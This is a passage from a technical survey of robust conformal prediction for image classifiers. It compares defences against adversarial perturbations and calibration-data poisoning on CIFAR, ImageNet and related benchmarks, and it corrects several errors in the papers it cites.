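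1. Choose a number $s$ between 0 and $\alpha$, and set $\tilde\alpha = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+s}$.
2. For each calibration example, draw $m$ random perturbations and score the true label at each perturbed input.
3. Take the $1 - \tilde\alpha$ quantile of these $m$ scores.
4. Sort the resulting $n$ quantiles and use the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+s) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\tau$.
5. At test time, score the received input once and return every label that scores at most $\tau$.

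With $\alpha = 0.1$, $s = 0.05$ and $n = 99$, step 3 takes roughly the 95th percentile of each example's scores, and step 4 takes the 95th smallest of the 99 results. If the quantiles were exact, about 95% of examples would each be covered under at least 94.7% of perturbations, so overall coverage would be at least about $0.95 \times 0.947 \approx 0.9$. A smaller $s$ protects fewer examples, but each against a larger share of perturbations.

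Standard conformal prediction meets the same condition if the defender adds one random perturbation to each calibration input. aPRCP also gives some control over how misses are distributed across examples, because most examples get a low miss rate of their own. BinCP later used a similar construction and also certifies how far an attack can lower a label's pass rate.

In Ghosh and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, RSCP far exceeded its target coverage and returned large sets, while aPRCP came closer to the target with smaller sets. This comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates the methods that made worst-case sets much smaller and because the two guarantees are very different.

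An adversary who can compute a gradient can defeat the guarantee for random perturbations. A small perturbation changes the score roughly in proportion to how far it moves the image along the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ typically moves it only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3072}$ in that direction, or 2% of the perturbation's length. Only one in twenty moves it more than about 3% towards a higher score. A gradient attack uses the full length, so it can raise the score about thirty times as much as the perturbations the threshold allows for. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a variant of aPRCP for adversarial examples, but this variant requires the defender to assume a particular attack.

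### Calibrating on one assumed attack

A defender who calibrates on attacked data keeps coverage at the target level if the adversary uses the same attack. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study calibration and test attacks that differ in strength. They use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step and changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount.

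Their analysis assumes weak attacks, a smooth network and a smooth density of scores. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ be the two attack strengths, $g$ the density of true-label scores at the threshold, and $c$ the average length of the score's gradient there. To first order,

$$\text{coverage} \;\approx\; 1 - \alpha - g\,c\,(\varepsilon_{\text{test}} - \varepsilon_{\text{cal}}).$$

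The published formula counts the difference in attack strength twice, apparently because of an algebra error, but this does not change the direction of the effect. Coverage falls from 90% to about 88% if the density is 0.5 and scores near the threshold rise by 0.06 under the calibration attack and by 0.10 under the test attack.

The formula implies that coverage rises steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, and it did on a vision transformer with ordinary training. When the test attack changed CIFAR-10 pixels by 10/255, coverage was 88.2% after calibration at 8/255 and 93.1% after calibration at 16/255. However, the prediction sets were hardly useful because they averaged 8.0 and 8.6 of the ten labels.

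Calibrating against stronger attacks also shifts the range of test attacks for which coverage stays close to the target. Calibration at 8/255 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. With calibration at 16/255, coverage stayed within those limits for test attacks from 13/255 to 18/255.

Qian and Xing also trained networks on FGSM-attacked images, which made the sets much smaller. But for two of these networks, the relation between strength and coverage broke down. The table gives CIFAR-10 coverage after calibration at 8/255:

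| Attack in training | Test attack 2/255 | Test attack 8/255 | Test attack 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% |

When networks were trained at 12/255 or 16/255, an attack at a quarter of the calibration strength lowered coverage far more than the calibration attack did, probably because the networks had learned to recognise strong one-step perturbations instead of resisting attacks in general. Qian and Xing give no results for clean images, but the trend suggests that coverage would be even lower on them.

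A stronger calibration attack could also reduce coverage. For the network trained at 12/255, under a test attack of 10/255, coverage fell from 91.2% to 88.8% when the calibration attack rose from 8/255 to 16/255. The abstract listed for ICML 2026 still repeats the claim that coverage varies monotonically with calibration strength. The claim holds if a stronger calibration attack raises every true label's score, because the threshold then rises too. But a longer FGSM step can overshoot the worst point and land on a less harmful one.

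An adversary can therefore break the guarantee with a stronger attack, a different one of equal strength, or in some cases a weaker one. Qian and Xing used only FGSM and did not test whether their thresholds hold against multi-step attacks such as PGD.

### A list of known attacks

The defender can calibrate on several attacks at once. *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* (Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the adversary knows the classifier completely but uses only attacks from a list the defender also has, with known settings. The defender runs every listed attack on each calibration example and keeps the result that gives the true label the lowest probability. The threshold is the usual quantile of the scores of these attacked examples. The method, PERCP, is a form of calibration-time certification that uses the worst listed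 attack instead of a certified bound. It works with any network and adds no computation at test time.

The theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ against every attack on the list. For HPS the proof is sound, because the lowest probability always gives the highest score. For APS this relation can fail, although Carlevaro and colleagues claim that it holds. Suppose one attack lowers the true label's probability to 0.30 and leaves it ranked first, while another lowers it to 0.40 and raises another label's to 0.60. Without randomization, the APS scores are 0.30 and 1.0. Calibration keeps the first attack because it gives the true label a lower probability, but the adversary can use the second. The theorem holds for any score if calibration keeps the highest score instead of the lowest probability.

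Carlevaro and colleagues defend the restriction to known attacks. They argue that a guarantee for the whole ball also covers perturbations that nobody could compute, so experiments cannot falsify it. But a robust coverage theorem rests on a proof, so it does not need experimental support, and it remains valid when somebody invents a better attack. PERCP's guarantee covers a new attack only after the defender adds that attack to the list and recalibrates, as Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge.

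Their experiments show how much the choice of attacks matters. On a CIFAR-10 network from a public ranking of robust models, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and a 90% target, they used each attack for both calibration and testing:

| Attack | Average set size |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.20 |
| FGSM | 2.53 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 6.30 |
| BIM (repeated FGSM steps), 100 steps | 6.94 |
| Most damaging of the four for each image | 7.08 |

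A defender who listed only FGSM would get small sets, but the set sizes for PGD and BIM suggest that the threshold would be much too low for either attack. The list also covers each attack only at particular settings, so an adversary who runs 200 steps instead of 100, or restarts PGD many times and keeps the best result, is using an unlisted attack.

The comparison with other robust methods is less informative. On the small networks from the VRCP experiments, PERCP's prediction sets reportedly averaged 1.67 labels on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on TinyImageNet, while those of standard conformal prediction averaged 1.75 and 35.9. PERCP's threshold comes from attacked scores, which under HPS are at least as high as the clean ones, so its sets cannot be smaller than the standard ones when the network, score and test inputs are the same. Some part of the set-up must have differed, so the figures do not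 measure how much the protection enlarges the sets.

### Choosing among models as a game

Different models may resist different attacks. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of a model as a zero-sum game in which the adversary picks an attack and the defender picks a model, possibly at random.

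Suppose two models keep their coverage under attacks A and B. Model 1 returns two labels on average under A and six under B, while model 2 returns five under A and three under B. A defender who always uses model 1 averages six labels in the worst case, and one who always uses model 2 averages five. A defender who uses model 1 a third of the time and model 2 otherwise averages four labels under either attack.

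In Luo and colleagues' experiments on medical images, the best strategy was often to use a single robust model. Randomizing among models does not help if one model is at least as good as the others under every attack. The solution covers only the attacks included in the game, and an adversary who learns which model the defender has drawn can choose the attack that works best against that model.

### Limits on the whole distribution

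The defender can assume a limit on how much the test distribution differs from the calibration distribution, instead of listing attacks. Aolaritei and colleagues use a Lévy-Prokhorov ball, which contains every distribution that an adversary can produce by moving each example by at most $\varepsilon$ and then replacing a share $\rho$ of the total probability with anything. This allows small changes to every example and large changes to a few.

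If moving an example by $\varepsilon$ changes its score by at most $M$, the score distribution stays within a ball of the same kind, with limits $M$ and $\rho$. The robust threshold is then

$$\tau_{\text{LP}} = Q(1 - \alpha + \rho) + M,$$

where $Q(p)$ is the $p$-quantile of clean true-label scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to safe planning, likewise describes one adjustment to the quantile's level and another to its value.

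With a 90% target, $\rho = 0.02$ and $M = 0.05$, the defender takes the 92% quantile of the clean scores and adds 0.05. At least 92% of true labels score below the quantile on clean data. A small change cannot push any of these scores above the raised threshold, and large changes affect at most 2% of the distribution, so at least 90% of true labels remain covered. With 99 calibration examples, the defender would use the 92nd smallest score instead of the 90th. If $\rho$ is larger than $\alpha$, the required level exceeds 100% and the set must contain every label.

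This threshold also works for attacks that move scores to values never seen in clean data, where f-divergence balls fail. In the two-label example, setting $M = 1$ and $\rho = 0$ restores 90% coverage, although most sets then contain both labels.

With $\rho = 0$, the formula reduces to the threshold $\tau + M$ of Gendler and colleagues, and the guarantee is as strong as robust coverage if $M$ is a proved bound. The guarantee is weaker if the defender estimates $M$ and $\rho$ from past shifts, because an adversary need not stay within those estimates. An adversary can defeat the threshold by raising more than a share $\rho$ of the scores by more than $M$. It can also select unaltered inputs whose prediction sets already miss the true label, which changes far more of the distribution than a small $\rho$ allows.

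*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction between level and value to compare conformal prediction with distributionally robust optimization. The latter optimizes for the worst distribution close to the observed one, where the Wasserstein distance measures closeness by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this comparison, conformal prediction raises the quantile's level, while Wasserstein optimization adds a margin to its value.

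They first apply both corrections without any attack, to account for an unlucky calibration set. Their guarantee requires coverage to reach the target for all but a small share of calibration sets. With 99 independent examples and a 90% target, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets.

How much a higher level raises the threshold depends on how densely the scores lie near it. Moving up five ranks raises the threshold by 0.005 if neighbouring scores are 0.001 apart, but by 0.1 if they are 0.02 apart. A well-chosen margin can avoid this overshoot, and the Wasserstein method also guarantees coverage for every distribution in its ball. However, the margin needed to guarantee coverage depends on properties of the unknown distribution, whereas the conformal correction can be applied without knowing them. For Lévy-Prokhorov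 shifts, Long and colleagues derive a threshold of each type with the same two-level guarantee.

### Certificates that are wrong for a few inputs

A defender can also keep the worst-case perturbation but allow the certificate to be wrong occasionally. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* does this for ordinary classification, where a certificate is a claim that no allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction. It replaces the full smoothing certificate with a proxy certificate (ProxC) that needs only one pass through the network. In its simplest form, ProxC certifies a prediction if the model's highest probability exceeds a cutoff $\lambda$.

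Calibration sets $\lambda$, using unlabelled images. For any perturbation within the radius, the method guarantees

$$\Pr\big[\text{the perturbation changed the prediction and the proxy approved it}\big] \le \alpha .$$

The probability is an average over images, calibration sets and the defender's noise. The calibration uses conformal risk control, and the version that takes the least computation needs one noisy pass per calibration image. As in RCP1, the defender lowers the error limit to allow for the attack. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.14$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit falls from 5% to 2.7%, so with 999 calibration images, $\lambda$ must be high enough to leave at most 26 errors instead of 49. Another version runs the full certificate on the calibration images but still uses a single pass to certify each test image.

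At these settings, the results for a ResNet on ImageNet were:

| Certificate | Images certified | Passes per test image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full smoothing if the proxy rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Each total includes 50 passes to choose the predicted label by majority vote, so the proxy alone reduces total work by a factor of 39, even though it reduces the work of certification by a factor of 1,950. Using the full certificate as a fallback reduces total work by only a factor of 2.4, but certifies slightly more images than full smoothing alone. The reported error rate was 2.3%, within the permitted 5%.

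The 5% limit is a share of all images, not of approved images. If the proxy approves 56% of images and makes as many errors as the guarantee permits, about one approval in eleven is wrong. An adversary who chooses which images to submit can search for these errors. Full smoothing leaves almost no such errors, because each of its approvals is valid for that particular image except for a small probability of sampling error. The fallback version has the same weakness as the proxy because it never checks the images that the proxy approves.

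## Adversarial training and the size of prediction sets

Most of the defences described so far change the score or the threshold, or train the network to suit a certificate. Adversarial training changes only the network. At each training step, it attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. This usually raises accuracy under attack. The published evidence is mixed on whether it also shrinks the prediction sets, although a more accurate model should need fewer labels to reach 90% coverage.

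The studies below attack the calibration images as well as the test images. Coverage therefore stays near the target when both sets of images receive the same attack, and the networks differ mainly in the size of their prediction sets.

### Full sets from an undefended network

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) first tested networks without adversarial training. On clean images, prediction sets averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Under a 100-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the sets kept their coverage but contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 possible labels.

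Calibrating on attacked images explains both results. Suppose the attack makes the network give a wrong label a probability of 0.999. The true label's APS score is then at least 0.999. If this happens on more than a tenth of the calibration images, the threshold is also at least 0.999, and the prediction set for a test image has to include labels to which the network gives almost no probability.

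### More accurate networks with larger sets

Liu and colleagues then compared three kinds of adversarial training. Standard adversarial training uses PGD-attacked images. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. MART gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. All three started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on attacked images. The table gives accuracy and average APS set size under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a 90% coverage target. Caltech-256 has 257 object classes and CUB-200 has 200 bird species.

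| Data | Standard | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.8%, 2.54 | 50.5%, 2.49 | 48.7%, 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9%, 14.3 | 26.3%, 12.2 | 27.4%, 15.3 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.4%, 23.7 | 43.7%, 22.8 | 44.6%, 28.9 |
| CUB-200 | 23.3%, 17.8 | 22.3%, 22.3 | 24.0%, 25.0 |

MART raised accuracy and enlarged the prediction sets on all four datasets. TRADES enlarged the sets only on CUB-200, where it also lowered accuracy. The AutoAttack evidence for the paper's conclusion that improved training often makes sets larger therefore comes mostly from MART.

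Coverage in this table ranges from about 92% to 95%. A likely reason is that the APS software returns at least one label even where the method calls for an empty set. MART's larger sets on CIFAR-10 partly reflect its higher coverage (94.6% against 93.3%). The results for 100-step PGD are easier to compare because coverage stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of 90%. Under that attack, TRADES gave larger sets than standard training on every dataset (27.6 labels against 23.8 on CIFAR-100, and 52.2 against 37.4 on CUB-200), although it was more accurate on three of the four.

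### Rank and entropy

Accuracy measures only how often the true label ranks first, but prediction sets with a 90% coverage target must also include the true label for most of the images where it ranks lower. Suppose network A ranks the true label first on 50% of attacked images and second or third on the rest. Network B ranks it first on 52% of the images but eighth on 15%. B is more accurate, but many of its sets need eight labels, while three are enough for A.

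The rank of the true label doesn't determine the size of the prediction set either. Suppose a ten-class network always ranks the true label first, but gives it a probability of 0.99 on half the images and only 0.11 on the other half, with the remainder spread evenly over the other nine labels. The unrandomized APS scores of the true labels are then 0.99 and 0.11, so the threshold is 0.99. Each low-probability image gets nine labels, because their probabilities add up to only 0.90. The APS sets therefore contain five labels on average, even though the network classifies every image correctly, whereas HPS would return one label for every image.

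The usual measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability is the entropy,

$$H(\hat f(x)) = -\sum_k \hat f(x)_k \log \hat f(x)_k .$$

Liu and colleagues found that TRADES and MART produced higher-entropy predictions on attacked images than standard adversarial training did, and they attribute the two methods' larger prediction sets to this higher entropy.

Their remedy, uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR), changes the loss on each attacked image to

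$$-\,w(r)\,\log \hat f(\tilde x)_y \;+\; 0.3\, H(\hat f(\tilde x)), \qquad w(r) = 1 + p_{\text{Beta}}\!\left(\tfrac{r-1}{K};\, 1.1,\, 5\right),$$

where $r$ is the rank of the true label, $K$ the number of classes and $p_{\text{Beta}}$ the density of a Beta distribution. The second parameter, 5 here, varied somewhat between experiments. With 100 classes, the weight is 1 for a correctly classified image, about 4.8 if the true label ranks second, and about 1.4 if it ranks 51st. Training therefore concentrates on near misses. It spends less effort on images that the network already gets right and on those it will probably never learn.

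The two changes also work separately. These are the set sizes under 100-step PGD, starting from standard adversarial training:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.10 | 23.8 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| With entropy term | 3.05 | 22.1 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| With rank weights | 3.11 | 22.6 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| With both | 3.10 | 22.5 | 36.2 | 33.1 |

The best reduction on each dataset ranges from 2% on CIFAR-10 to 18% on Caltech-256. Some reductions under AutoAttack look larger, such as from 14.3 to 11.6 labels on CIFAR-100, but coverage also fell there, from 92.0% to 91.2%.

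The prediction sets shrank even though accuracy fell. On Caltech-256, the rank weights shrank the sets by eight labels while accuracy under attack dropped from 47.5% to 45.4%. Adding the entropy term to TRADES cut accuracy much more, from 47.1% to 39.6%, and still shrank the sets from 44.8 labels to 38.8.

Two further experiments, which made the opposite changes, support the explanation. Label smoothing, which raises entropy, enlarged the Caltech-256 sets from 43.2 to 46.4 labels. Weights that grow steadily with rank, and so favour the hardest images, enlarged them to 48.4. The benefit also held under an attack designed to maximize entropy.

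Liu and colleagues describe their method as consistently better across attack budgets, but on Caltech-256 the rank weights alone made the prediction sets slightly larger at attack strengths of 12/255 (79.8 labels against 78.8) and 16/255 (142 against 137). Using both changes together still made the sets slightly smaller at these strengths.

The paper also gives a theorem that the expected set size is at most the Beta-weighted loss. However, the appendix multiplies the weights by constants that depend on the network, and one of these can grow as the loss falls, so reducing the loss need not reduce the bound. The proof also uses a lemma that the average set size is at most the average rank of the true label. The lemma is false as stated, because in the ten-class example above the average rank is 1 and the average set has five labels. Given these problems, the support for the method comes from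 its experiments rather than the theorem.

### Training against the set-inflating attack

Bao and colleagues train directly on OPSA, their attack on set size. Their defence, OPSA-AT, gives each label a soft membership in the prediction set,

$$m_k = \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{\tau - S(\tilde x, k)}{T}\right),$$

and minimizes

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k \ne y} m_k - m_y}_{\text{wrong labels in, true label out}} + \;\lambda \underbrace{\sum_k m_k}_{\text{set size}} \;=\; (1+\lambda)\sum_{k\neq y} m_k \;-\; (1-\lambda)\, m_y .$$

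The published formula has the opposite sign on the first part, which would reward the network for including wrong labels in the prediction set, but the surrounding text makes the intended sign clear. The rearranged form on the right also shows that $\lambda$ has to be below 1, because above 1 training would push the true label out of the set.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Split the batch into a training part and a calibration part.
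2. Run ten steps of OPSA on the training part, against the current network.
3. Compute $\tau$ as the exact quantile of the true-label scores in the calibration part.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the attacked images, with $\tau$ held fixed.

The loop resembles robust conformal training, but an attack replaces the noise and the raised threshold. The attack's objective is the number of labels ranked higher than the true one, whereas the network minimizes the loss above.

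On CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT gave the smallest sets under every attack tested. Under OPSA itself they averaged 3.11 labels. A variant that replaces the exact quantile with a smooth approximation during training averaged 3.37, and TRADES, the best of the methods that do not train on OPSA, averaged 4.02. On the other two datasets the ranking depends on the attack. (APGD is a form of PGD that adapts its step size.)

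| Data | Attack | OPSA-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 33.7 | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| | APGD, 100 steps | 16.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| | OPSA | 32.1 | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| mini-ImageNet | none | 17.0 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 27.4 | 43.2 | 30.5 |
| | APGD, 100 steps | 22.6 | 25.7 | 16.2 |
| | OPSA | 27.6 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

On CIFAR-100, OPSA-AT and TRADES are practically tied under OPSA, and TRADES does better under the other two attacks. On mini-ImageNet, OPSA-AT helps against PGD and OPSA but adds about six labels to the prediction sets for clean images. Small batches may have limited its performance, since memory restricted them to 200 images and Bao and colleagues recommend 500 to 1,000 for 100 classes. OPSA-AT is also slow to train, taking 1,642 seconds for 100 batches of CIFAR-10, compared with 655 for PGD training and 321 for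 TRADES.

The CIFAR-10 gain is hard to interpret because the PGD-trained baseline classified only 48.5% of clean images correctly, while the corresponding network of Liu and colleagues reached 89.8%. Their standard adversarial training gave sets averaging 3.10 labels on CIFAR-10 and 23.8 on CIFAR-100 under 100-step PGD, compared with 3.24 and 33.7 for OPSA-AT under 40-step PGD. The architectures and scores differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but starting from a well-pretrained network seems to help at least as much as using a loss designed for conformal prediction.

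Accuracy was a good guide to set size in these CIFAR-10 experiments, and the only reversal was between the two least accurate networks. Under 40-step PGD, OPSA-AT had 57% accuracy and sets of 3.2 labels, TRADES 51% and 4.0, PGD training 44% and 4.5, and MART 34% and 5.2. Accuracy was a poor guide in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, where accuracies were mostly within three points of each other. Together, these results suggest to me that large differences in accuracy outweigh other influences on set size, and that entropy and the lower ranks determine which network has smaller sets when accuracies are similar.

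### A bound on expected set size

Qian and Xing compare adversarial training with no defence at all, and they offer a formula for why it should help. Under HPS, a label enters the set if its probability is at least $1-\tau$. Let $p$ be the probability of the true label, treated as a single number for all images, and assume that every way of dividing the remaining $1-p$ among the $K-1$ wrong labels is equally likely. A given wrong label then receives more than a share $t$ of the remainder with probability $(1-t)^{K-2}$, so

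$$\mathbb E\,|C| \;\le\; \text{coverage} + (K-1)\left(1 - \frac{1-\tau}{1-p}\right)^{K-2} .$$

With ten classes, $\tau = 0.8$ and $p = 0.4$, the second term is 0.35 wrong labels per set. Raising $p$ to 0.6 reduces it to 0.04.

If adversarial training raises $p$ and lowers $\tau$ on attacked images, the fraction in the formula grows and the bound falls. The paper states that the fraction shrinks and that the bound increases with the fraction. Both statements are reversed, but the errors cancel, so the paper still concludes that the bound falls. The premise about $p$ comes from a theorem on two-layer networks. The assumption that probability is divided evenly among the wrong labels fits attacked images badly, because an attack tends to concentrate probability on one wrong label.

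In the experiments, a vision transformer faced one-step FGSM attacks at 8/255 in both calibration and testing:

| Attack in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.97 | 70.5 | 160 |
| 4/255 | 4.38 | 17.1 | 137 |
| 8/255 | 2.71 | 4.9 | 178 |
| 12/255 | 1.11 | 3.1 | 136 |

The reductions in set size are large on the CIFAR datasets but modest on TinyImageNet, where training at 8/255 made the sets bigger. The most impressive CIFAR-10 figure, 1.11 labels, is the least trustworthy because that network's coverage fell to 71% under a weaker attack. The network had probably learned to recognise FGSM. The network trained at 4/255 had no such fall in coverage on CIFAR-10, so its drop from 8.0 labels to 4.4 is better evidence that adversarial training shrinks the sets.

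### Why the findings differ

The two main results are compatible because they use different baselines. Qian and Xing find that adversarial training gives smaller sets under attack than ordinary training. The study by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this, since its undefended networks produce nearly full sets. The larger sets in that study appear when one kind of adversarial training replaces another. The two studies also use different attacks and scores. FGSM is much weaker than PGD or AutoAttack, and HPS is less sensitive than APS to a flat spread of probability.

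The papers seem to contradict each other on entropy. Qian and Xing credit the smaller sets to "increased output entropy", though they report no measurements of it, while Liu and colleagues add a term to reduce it. Both can be right about their own comparison. Suppose an attacked, undefended network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.991 and the other nine labels, including the true one, 0.001 each. The entropy is only about 0.07, but if many images look like this, HPS has to include all ten labels. After adversarial training, the network might give the wrong label 0.5, the true label 0.3 and the other eight 0.025 each. Entropy has risen to about 1.4, and two labels are enough. Once the true label ranks near the top, putting less probability on the remaining labels can shrink the sets further.

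### The cost on clean images

A user pays for adversarial training in two places, and the figures from Liu and colleagues move in opposite directions:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 1.03 | nearly 10 | 2.39 | nearly 100 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.62 | 3.10 | 6.19 | 23.8 |
| TRADES | 1.72 | 3.31 | 8.17 | 27.6 |

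Cresswell cites this study as evidence that adversarial training makes models more uncertain and enlarges prediction sets even on clean data. The study's clean-data results support this, with sets more than twice as large on CIFAR-100. Under attack, the same training shrinks the sets by about three quarters. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

The set sizes reported for clean images are probably smaller than a deployed predictor would return, because the coverage reported with them suggests that the threshold was calibrated on clean images. A deployed predictor has one threshold and cannot lower it for clean inputs unless it can recognise them. In Qian and Xing's experiments, with calibration at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 4/255 returned an average of 4.34 labels for images attacked at 2/255, almost the same as the 4.38 it returned at full strength.

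### No guarantee from training alone

Adversarial training by itself does not guarantee robust coverage. It lowers the loss at the perturbations that one attack found on the training images, but does not limit how much another perturbation can raise the score of a new image. Calibrating on attacked data adds a guarantee only for that attack, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. None of the three studies tested clean calibration followed by an attack, so their coverage figures provide little evidence about coverage against an unanticipated adversary.

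A defender can use an adversarially trained network as the base model for a certified method. However, a network that resists PGD may still be inaccurate under the random noise used in smoothing, or have bounds too loose for verification.

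## How corrupted calibration data move the threshold

The defences described so far assume that the calibration examples are genuine. If an adversary can corrupt some of them, counting ranks gives the exact worst-case effect on the threshold.

### Counting ranks

With $n = 99$ and a 90% target, the threshold $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the adversary replaces five of the nine scores above $\tau$ with scores smaller than all the others. Every original score up to and including $\tau$ then moves up five ranks, so the new threshold is the original 85th smallest score. A clean test score is still equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among the original scores, so coverage is exactly 85%.

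The adversary can enlarge the prediction sets by replacing low calibration scores with huge ones. Replacing five scores moves the threshold from the 90th smallest clean score to the 95th, and replacing nine moves it to the largest. Replacing ten leaves only 89 clean scores, so the 90th smallest score is a huge one and every prediction set contains every label.

In general, let $m = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and write $S_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th smallest clean score. An adversary who replaces $k$ scores can move the threshold to any point in the range

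$$S_{(m-k)} \;\le\; \tilde\tau \;\le\; S_{(m+k)}, \qquad \text{with coverage from } \frac{m-k}{n+1} \text{ to } \frac{m+k}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit holds only while $k \le n - m$. One more replacement removes any limit on the threshold.

Each replacement changes coverage by the same amount in either direction. An attacker must replace $n - m + 1$ examples, or about a share $\alpha$ of the data, to make the sets useless, but about a share $1 - \alpha$ to reduce coverage to zero. A higher coverage target makes it easier to inflate the sets. At a 99% target with 99 examples, the threshold is the largest score, so corrupting one example is enough to make the sets useless.

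More calibration data reduces the coverage loss only if the number of corrupted examples stays fixed. Five corrupted scores among 9,999 lower coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points, but corrupting 5% of the scores can still lower it by five points. A larger calibration set also makes the loss easier to notice. With 99 examples, coverage varies by about three points from one clean calibration set to the next, so a five-point loss could be due to chance. With 1,000 examples, it varies by about one point, so a user who checked coverage on fresh, trustworthy labels would see that something was wrong.

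### What the adversary can change

Few adversaries can set scores directly, although a participant who reports scores to a central server can. The table shows how far ten changes can move coverage from 90% in the running example, if the adversary can give the affected examples any score:

| Ten changes | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Replace scores of its choice | 80% | 100%, every label in every set |
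| Replace scores picked at random | 88.9% | 100%, every label in every set |
| Insert new examples | 89% | 99% |
| Delete examples | 81% | 91% |

An attacker's choice of which calibration scores to replace matters a great deal for lowering coverage but hardly at all for raising it. A randomly chosen score is probably already below the threshold, so making it tiny has little effect, while making it huge raises the threshold by one rank.

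Insertion is also a poor way to lower coverage. Each tiny score inserted pushes the clean scores back one place, but it also lengthens the list, which raises the required rank by 0.9. The adversary would need 50 insertions to lower coverage to 85%, the level that five replacements achieve. Deleting the highest scores lowers coverage much more effectively than insertion.

An adversary who can change only labels can replace an example's score only with the score of another label for the same input. To lower the threshold, the adversary relabels examples that the model confidently misclassifies. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for an image of a dog, relabelling the image "cat" lowers its HPS score from at least 0.95 to 0.05. An ambiguous image is less useful. If the model gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9 whatever the label. Raising the threshold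 is easier, because nearly every image has some label with a probability close to zero. In regression, the label can be any number, so the adversary can give an example any absolute error.

If the adversary can make only small changes to features, so that no score moves by more than $M$, the threshold cannot move by more than $M$ either, however many examples the adversary edits. Suppose that $\tau = 0.80$, that neighbouring scores are 0.01 apart, and that $M = 0.02$. The adversary can lower the scores 0.79 and 0.80 to 0.77 and 0.78, which makes 0.78 the new threshold and reduces coverage to 88%. Editing more examples cannot lower the threshold further. In the feature-poisoning model of Zargarbashi and colleagues, both this limit and the limit on the number of edits apply.

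### Random label errors usually enlarge the sets

Ordinary labelling mistakes tend to raise the threshold. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple kind of noise that replaces each calibration label, with probability $\epsilon$, by one drawn uniformly from all $K$ labels. The proof assumes that the classifier correctly ranks the labels of every input by probability.

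Take one input and any cutoff $t$. With a correct ranking, the labels that score at most $t$ are the $j$ most probable ones, for some $j$. Let $p$ be their total probability. The noisy label is one of them with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,\frac{j}{K} \;\le\; p,$$

because the $j$ most probable of $K$ labels always hold at least a share $j/K$ of the probability. If the top three of ten labels hold 95% and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noisy label is among them only 88.5% of the time. Noisy labels therefore score higher than clean ones overall, so the threshold rises and clean test labels keep at least 90% coverage. Einbinder and colleagues prove the result for APS without randomization. Their version for HPS assumes a classifier that knows the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, although the argument above needs only the ranking.

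Real classifiers do not rank every input correctly. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, prove the same conclusion under a weaker condition. Among inputs of each true class $i$, the true label must tend to score lower than any particular wrong label $c$:

$$\Pr[S(X, c) \le q \mid Y = i] \;\le\; \Pr[S(X, i) \le q \mid Y = i] \quad \text{for every } q .$$

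The errors may favour some classes over others, but they must not depend on the input in any other way.

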